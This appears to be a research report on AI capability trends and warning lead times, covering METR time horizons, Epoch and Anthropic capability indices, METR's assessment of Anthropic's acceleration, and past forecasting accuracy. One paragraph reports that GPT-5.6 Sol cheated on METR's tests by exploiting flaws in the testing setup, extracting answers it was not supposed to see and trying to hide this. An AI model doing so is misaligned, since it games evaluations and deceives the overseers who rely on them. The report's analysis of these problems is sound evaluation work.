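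Resilience can reduce the harm, and the modest rise in exploited flaws is encouraging. But even if risks begin with deployment, they may not be delayed, because the first deployment may come within hours of the capability. For loss of control, that deployment may happen inside the developer, before the public knows the model exists. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of good regulation, new curbs on automated trading, came only after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market fall to which such trading probably contributed. Learning from an accident works only if the accident is small enough to recover from.

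### Two lead times from one view

The table shows the difference, using the earlier figures of 24 months to reach a dangerous capability, another 60 for adoption, and 27 for officials to recognise the sign and respond.

| | Usable warning of wide economic use | Usable warning of misuse or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 57 months | −3 months |
| Capability progress doubles | 45 months | −15 months |
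| Capability progress doubles and adoption takes half as long | 15 months | −15 months |

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect adoption to take far longer than 60 months. If it took 20 years, about as long as electricity took to go from 5% to 50% of factory power, officials would have almost 20 years of usable warning of economic change at the present pace of AI progress, and nearly 18 even if the capability arrived tomorrow. Labour ministries and schools could reasonably plan on having years to prepare. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI's social effects are harder to predict than its technical progress, so ministries and schools might not know what to prepare for.

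None of those years count as usable warning for misuse or loss of control. That warning ends when someone who could misuse a capable system first gets one, or when a developer first gives such a system enough access to cause serious harm. Resilience would help most if institutions built it before then, so the officials in the example would have to start at least three months before the first clear sign appeared.

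## How fast AI capabilities have improved

The officials in the earlier examples had 24 months between the first clear sign and the dangerous capability, but that number was only an illustration. A realistic estimate has to start from how quickly AI has improved. METR tracks the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, while Epoch AI and Anthropic combine scores from many benchmarks into a single index. Both kinds of measure show progress speeding up in about 2024, and progress in Anthropic's models seems to have sped up again since October 2025.

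### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays specialists in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, with about five years' experience on average, to complete a set of tasks as quickly as they can. Training a simple classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, takes about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. For most tasks, METR defines the task's length as the average time of the people who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that links the model's chance of success to the task's length.

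METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes this as a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. With task length on a logarithmic scale, it has the form

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)**

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so the time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

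Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points imply a *b* of about 0.58, and on that curve the model has roughly a one-in-three chance of completing a 16-hour task.

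A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who could keep trying would therefore complete more than half of such tasks, but the model would still fail at many of them however often it tried.

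### From seven months to about four

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also suggested that growth might have been faster since 2024, and later data support this. *METR Time Horizons*, which uses the larger set of tasks METR adopted in January 2026, reports growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives METR's doubling time as four months. Epoch AI found a smaller change in the same data, with growth 40% faster from October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

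The table lists some of METR's estimates. They come from two versions of its task set, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Model | When METR published the estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
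| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | Between 11 and more than 270 hours |

The later estimates are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The estimated horizon doubled 3.6 times, or roughly once every three months, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which came out about a year later. The doubling time would be about five months if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, and about two months if it was 66 hours.

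This uncertainty comes partly from a shortage of long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's set take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. When it released the larger set in January 2026, METR acknowledged that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks. Earlier results had a similar weakness. *How to game the METR plot* points out that just 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for comparing the leading models of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed almost 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every two-to-four-hour task.

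A different problem arose with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more than any other public model METR had tested. It exploited flaws in the testing setup, extracted answers it was not supposed to see, and then tried to hide what it had done. Its time horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts those attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if they are treated in other ways. METR considers neither number reliable. The difference between them is more than four doublings, or well over a year of progress at the recent pace.

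By September 2026, METR was also relying on other evidence. It had ten working days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and evaluated it on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of judging conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that needed judgement than at coding.

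### Clean tasks and messy work

Critics doubt that we can learn much about real work from the trend. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls many of the tasks extremely unrealistic. A computer scores every task, so each needs a clear answer. None involves working with or competing against other agents, few penalize a single mistake, and few require careful use of a limited resource. METR itself lists these differences from real work. Witkin also objects that METR timed too few people and drew them from a narrow circle.

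METR agrees that its times probably overstate how long an expert needs, because the people it pays don't know the project as an employee would. If the times are too long by the same factor on every task, the doubling time doesn't change. For example, if an employee would need a quarter of the time on every task, a 16-hour horizon would really be 4 hours. That would set the trend back by two doublings, or seven months if each takes 3.5 months. The error would distort the pace only if the factor grew with the length of the task, which is plausible because long projects depend more on background knowledge.

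AI may be further behind in other kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every 3.5 months, a field whose horizon is a tenth as long is about a year behind. People who work in that field would have some extra time if AI improves there at the same rate.

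The gap is easiest to see where a computer cannot judge the result. In March 2026, METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests of a popular coding benchmark. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who expects adoption to limit the pace of change, welcomed these tests and was not surprised by the results.

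These objections weaken the time horizon as a measure of when AI could do most jobs. They matter less for computer attacks, because a working exploit is easy to check and METR's tasks include cybersecurity.

### How an index joins benchmarks

METR's time horizon mostly covers technical work, and most single benchmarks cover even less. A benchmark also stops being informative once every new model scores close to 100%. A capabilities index avoids this problem by combining easy benchmarks with hard ones. If some models have been tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, a statistician can use their scores to work out how much harder the second is. This puts all the models on one scale, including old models tested only on the easy benchmark and new models tested only on the hard one.

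Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the method for an index of mathematical ability:

**chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))**

The model's ability is *θ*, the question's difficulty is *d*, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly 50% of the time, a model one unit better 73%, and a model two units better 88%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match all the recorded answers at once.

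The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works on the same principle but uses a much wider mix of benchmarks. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 came out about 14 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so progress in that period averaged about 1.4 points a month. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. That interval spans nearly five months of progress at the same rate, so the index is better at showing a trend over several years than a change between two models.

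An index ranks models fairly well, but equal gains may not be equally important. A three-point gain might take a model from almost completing a cyberattack to completing it, while a ten-point gain elsewhere on the scale might make little difference. Researchers can therefore measure how fast the index rises without knowing how close models are to a dangerous capability.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

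In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, its mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which means steady progress, and the steepest was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a definite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier AI models only, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another model and repeated the test. Curves that match past results only by chance usually do badly on this kind of test.

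Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the fourth, WeirdML, showed none. On the first three, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, first appeared in 2024. They started with a one-off jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the best ECI score grew 90% faster from April 2024 than before, close to the lower end of that range.

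This result may reflect a one-time shift to a faster but steady rate of progress, after companies found a better way to train and run models, rather than AI improving itself. Epoch AI cannot say which part of the change mattered, because within a few months developers let models use more computing power when answering and made heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and gets a reward for success. But several curves that keep getting steeper predicted the data nearly as well as the two straight lines, so the test does not rule out continuing acceleration.

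The WeirdML result suggests that the speed-up covered a narrower range of tasks than it appears. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused on training models for these conditions. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. However, WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it may have missed a speed-up.

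*METR Time Horizons* went further and predicted that the pace would fall again in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning began as a small share of companies' spending on compute, so they could increase it much faster than their total budgets. Suppose a company's compute triples every year while the part it uses for reinforcement learning grows tenfold. If that part starts at 1% of the total, it reaches 37% after three years, and another tenfold increase in the fourth year would take more compute than the company has. This is a good reason to expect the gains from reinforcement learning to slow eventually. At Anthropic, though, progress sped up in 2026.

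### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the trend on the company's own version of the index, the AECI. The AECI includes Anthropic's internal benchmarks, so its scores differ from Epoch AI's. On Anthropic's chart, Mythos Preview was roughly eight points ahead of Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. At the earlier rate of about 15.5 points a year, that gain would have taken about six months.

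Anthropic's estimate of how much the pace had increased depended on which model it assumed began the change. Growth had risen to 28.8 points a year (1.86 times the earlier rate) if the change began with Opus 4.5, or to 67.4 points a year (4.28 times) if it began with Opus 4.6. The larger figure is based on only two months of progress, so one unusually good model could produce it.

Nine days later Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. This made the 4.28-fold estimate look much less believable, but it was a poor test of whether the pace had changed. Anthropic had developed Opus 4.7 at almost the same time as Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview could have contributed little to it. Mythos Preview may also have been larger and used more compute. And announcing a weaker model doesn't make Anthropic's best model any less capable.

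Anthropic said it had interviewed the people responsible and that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. It withheld the details as too sensitive to publish. If the account is right, the jump was the kind of advance that people sometimes make rather than an early sign of the research loop, and another might not follow soon.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

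METR was then able to check whether the faster pace had lasted. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, training efficiency records, compute use and employee surveys. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that they also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees. METR accepts no payment for such work, although the companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

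METR used the AECI to measure a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. This is the central finding, and it was used earlier to calculate usable warning. For well-specified tasks in general, METR judges the acceleration to be in a wider range, 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

The estimate of 1.9 is close to the 1.86 that Anthropic calculated in April, so the more modest reading of the Mythos Preview jump has held up. Much of the new evidence comes from models the public has never used. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7, and that METR got a higher figure by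 adding newer, unreleased models. thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single step in an otherwise steady trend, but the internal models make that much harder to argue.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. Other causes played a large part in late 2025, which fits the company's account of Mythos Preview.

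The cause of faster progress affects how much warning there will be, because a human insight may raise the pace once, while AI's contribution can grow with every new model. For now, people at Anthropic mostly use AI as an assistant. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous research would soon play a larger role.

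Surveys of Anthropic's staff add little to this evidence. In October, employees reported a 12-fold productivity gain, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, partly because employees answered with little thought. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR had criticised a previous survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

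The earlier claim of a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview met similar doubts. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research explained that, taken literally, the number means Anthropic would be just as happy if it had no AI but its employees did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

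### How the estimate of 1.9 could be wrong

METR gives several reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. The AECI concentrates on tasks a computer can check, so progress in judgement may have sped up less or not at all. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. If its earlier rate was 20% below what was normal for a leading company, for example, the real acceleration would be about 1.5. METR may also have given too little weight to improvements unrelated to AI, though this would affect its explanation of the acceleration more than its estimate of the size.

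The estimate could also be too low. Some of Anthropic's growth rates had risen further just before the assessment ended, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. The pace could increase again as AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the work and is not confident in that conclusion.

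Readers cannot settle these doubts because Anthropic redacted evidence, but even people who saw that evidence disagreed. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

The assessment also covers only Anthropic, so it does not show that the whole industry has doubled its pace. If it had, that speedup would come on top of the one in 2024, because METR's baseline begins in March 2024, about when the ECI started to grow 1.9 times as fast, according to Epoch AI. Multiplying the two speedups gives about 3.6 times the pace of 2022 and 2023. That is probably too high for the industry, since Anthropic may have started slowly, but it shows why forecasts based on the old trend overestimated the time available.

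### From doubling times to lead time

Suppose officials treat a 16-hour time horizon as the first clear sign and want to be ready before AI can complete tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours. The number of doublings is

**log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4**

At seven months each, these doublings take about 24 months, which happens to match the lead time in the earlier examples. At 3.5 months each, they take 12 months. If the first takes 3.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 10.5 months.

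The table also includes a more distant target, tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours), which is seven doublings away. It subtracts the usual 27 months for recognition and response. The last row assumes that Anthropic's speed-up of 1.9 also applies to time horizons, which nobody has shown.

| Time per doubling | Lead time to one-month tasks | Usable warning | Lead time to one-year tasks | Usable warning |
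|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months | −3 months | 49 months | +22 months |
| 3.5 months | 12 months | −15 months | 24 months | −3 months |
| 3.5 months, then 10% less each time | 10.5 months | −16.5 months | 18 months | −9 months |
| 1.8 months (3.5 ÷ 1.9) | 6 months | −21 months | 13 months | −14 months |

Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours when Anthropic announced it in April 2026, so about eight months of this lead time had passed by early December. AI will reach one-month tasks in spring 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in spring 2027 if it doubles every 3.5 months. On the fastest assumption, AI already reached them in October 2026, probably inside a company. If the best model in December already had a 64-hour horizon, one-month tasks would be only about ten months away with a seven-month doubling time and five months away with a 3.5-month one.

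Whether the doublings are getting shorter changes the projected date for one-month tasks by only about six weeks, far less than the uncertainty in a single measurement. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, covers 13 months of progress at 3.5 months per doubling. For one-year tasks, the difference would be six months, so officials could lose half a year of lead time before the change was clear in the data. The doublings also can't keep shrinking in this pattern indefinitely, because all the future ones would add up to 35 months, after which the time horizon would be infinite.

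The required success rate affects lead time much more. The 50% and 80% horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 were also 3.4 doublings apart. If other models have a similar gap, then once AI can complete one-month tasks half the time, it would need another 12 months at the faster pace to complete them 80% of the time. A company that wants to hand over long research projects without checking every step may have to wait for that level of reliability or higher, while an attacker who loses little by failing may not have to wait.

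## How well past forecasts anticipated AI progress

The dates for one-month and one-year tasks came from extending a trend line. An extrapolation like this can provide a lead time if the trend continues or changes pace in a way somebody can estimate, the measure tracks what officials care about, and somebody knows which value on it marks transformative change.

The AI Futures Project had trouble with the last of these when it used METR's time horizons to forecast the automated coder, an AI that could do all of a leading company's coding. Nobody knows how long a time horizon such a system needs, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt that any finite horizon would settle whether a system qualifies. Guesses about the threshold can change a forecast considerably. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo cut the required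 horizon (at 80% success) from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removed about 1.6 doublings, which at his estimate of four months per doubling brought the expected date forward by about six months with no change in the trend.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores are the easiest to check, because the measure is fixed and the outcome is a number. In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group offered prizes to professional forecasters for predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best system at the time scored 6.9% on MATH. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, reported that the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and that the actual score was 50.3%. Their central estimate had scores passing 50% only in 2025, so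 anyone planning around it would have been about three years late.

Steinhardt had thought the crowd too optimistic about MATH, and he suspects most machine-learning researchers would have done worse. He also paid a respected forecasting group about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score separately, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their range. The size of the crowd's miss was partly luck, because the record score came out on the day the forecasts were due to be judged. One reader suggested the forecasters could have looked at how quickly scores rise after researchers introduce a benchmark. On an earlier language test called Lambada, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

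Image classifiers became robust to deliberately misleading pictures somewhat more slowly than the forecasters predicted. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reports that a year later the crowd's range for MATH contained the true score, but its MMLU forecast missed badly again.

A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities participants gave to the AI results that occurred.

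| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people overestimated progress in clean energy, so they were not cautious about technology in general. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and the experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air was 60 times the actual amount.

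Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and one extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, so the result is less encouraging for extrapolation than it appears. A rule that assumes no change can score well for years and still fail at the turning point, when officials most need an accurate forecast.

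By 2025, year-ahead forecasts had improved a lot. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers of 421 people, most of them fairly junior and expecting rapid progress, with results at the end of that year.

| Measure | Value when forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after OpenAI's o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
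| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were close, except in computer security. The last two rows, revenue and public concern, matter more for warning. Revenue, which Christiano considers one of the better early signs, grew almost twice as much as expected, while public concern barely changed. If that pattern holds, public recognition of a capability may lag even when forecasters anticipate it.

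The respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give much help to people with only basic training, so they underestimated the kind of dangerous capability that officials would want to hear about first.

Accuracy on short-run forecasts is not a guide to whose long-run forecast to trust. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected AI to surpass people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the early questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about catastrophic risk.

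### Abilities that appear suddenly

The leap on MATH came just as researchers began arguing about whether anyone could predict such leaps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. On some arithmetic problems, scores stayed near zero while training compute grew many times over, then rose steeply. If dangerous abilities arrive this way, extrapolation would give no warning before they appear.

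Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answered in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Many tests give a mark only if the whole answer is correct. If a model gets each of *n* digits right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

**chance that the whole answer is right = pⁿ**

If a test requires all ten digits of an answer to be correct, a model that gets 50% of digits right scores 0.1%. At 70% it scores 3%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 98% it scores 82%. The published score therefore seems to jump suddenly even though the underlying skill improves steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, much of the suddenness disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the apparently emergent abilities in a large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules, both of which penalize near misses heavily.

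This explains many of the charts well, but it is less reassuring about danger. An exploit either works or fails, so an all-or-nothing score may be the right one. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets 95% of steps right succeeds less than 1% of the time, while one that gets 99% right succeeds 37% of the time. Evaluators could foresee that rise if they measured single steps and knew how many the attack needed, but if they tested only complete attacks, they would see almost no successes and then a sudden increase.

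Later research looked for ways to predict new abilities in advance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which makes the rise in performance appear at a lower level of general ability. Based on where the rise appeared, they could sometimes predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have the skill. That would give about a year's notice for a developer whose training compute quadruples every year. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one. These methods help most when the tester already knows which ability to look for and has a family of smaller models to train, and that tester is usually the developer.

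### Twenty years between two forecasts

Forecasts of the larger milestones cannot be scored yet, and they differ widely. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. In November the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

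The milestones differ in that "every occupation" allows no exceptions, while "virtually all tasks" allows some. But beating the top experts is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional, so wording probably explains only a small part of the 20-year gap. The forecasts also rest on different conditions. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the panel answered before METR's report and the autumn's results in mathematics. Superforecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress since 2021, which is a reason to give the 2047 forecast less weight but doesn't show that 2027 is right.

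### How one group's dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published its revisions in unusual detail. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes automated research leading to superintelligence during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, though many readers took the title as a prediction. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median, the date by which he gave even odds, was already 2028.

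The table gives the median dates forecast by Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland. The January entries come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and the later updates. The last two columns refer to AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Automated coder, Lifland | Matches top experts, Kokotajlo | Matches top experts, Lifland |
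|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | — | — | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | — | — |

The dates moved later during 2025 because progress seemed slower than in the scenario and because Lifland corrected errors in an earlier model. The group released a new model in December 2025, with the late dates shown in the second row. Newspapers then reported a delay, and several measured it by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with a median from the new one. In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again, mainly because METR's time horizons were doubling faster than it had assumed.

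These shifts are large compared with the time institutions need. In January, Kokotajlo's median forecast put the automated coder about 46 months away. Officials who needed the usual 27 months to recognise a sign and respond would have had 19 months to spare. Seven months later, in mid-August, his median put it 15 months away, so officials starting then would have been a year late. Part of the change may come from definitions, since in August the group began stating explicitly that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

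By August the forecasters preferred a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. The simplest version of the calculation is

**months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))**

Kokotajlo estimated that present uplift was 2, that an automated coder would provide an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months. On these estimates, an automated coder would arrive in 5 × log₂(19), or 21, months, in May 2028. If present uplift were 1.2, near the low end of the evidence, the date would be May 2029. If present uplift were 2 but the doubling time were 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest after a correction, the date would be November 2027.

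The full model gave similar dates whether the group used uplift, revenue or time horizons. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The reason is modest because the same people chose the inputs each time, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

After METR's report on Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model run, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a factor between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, according to thezvi. Events given a 4% chance should happen about one time in 25, so one miss is not enough to reject the model. But the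 August update had judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, and the speed-up estimated in November was five months ahead of the scenario.

All of the update's forecasters now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would prefer to its human researchers, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They based this forecast partly on several separate extrapolations.

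| Method | What it extends | Projected date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Research taste | Recent progress in judging which ideas to test, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing gain in research speed from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
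| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | An explosion driven by software alone | During 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff members' own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |

The dates span about 16 months. With a 27-month delay, officials starting in December 2026 would be roughly two years late for the earliest date and eight months late for the latest, so the choice of method hardly matters for them. The methods are also not independent checks, because most depend on data from one company, and some on what its employees believe about their own work. The filtered model gives later dates when it must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May.

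The best evidence against the November dates concerns how well benchmarks reflect real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real work tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Everyday use may understate what a model can do, since people tend to give it tasks they already trust it with. Even so, a widening gap is what one would expect if benchmarks were becoming less representative of real work.

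### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Mathematics offers a clearer test of warning, because it is clear whether a problem has been solved and people had recorded their forecasts. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, November 2025) reported that the median forecast among 339 experts was a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) set a stricter condition, requiring AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

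OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recounts that superforecasters still gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, a Millennium problem that dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how regularly the prime numbers occur. Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent groups confirmed the next day that it was correct.

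Zvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Metaculus forecasters expected a proof of the hypothesis in the 2040s when asked in July, and still expected it in about 2035 just before the proof was announced. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before the announcement. The night before the news, a dinner guest asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether a proof would take several more years. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that he answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

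There had been signs, though most came late.

| Earlier result | Date | Notice before the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | 16 months |
| OpenAI resolves the Erdős unit distance conjecture | 20 May 2026 | 6 months |
| OpenAI solves Navier–Stokes | September 2026 | About 2 months |
| OpenAI releases 706 results at once, and solves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 6 October 2026 | 6 weeks |

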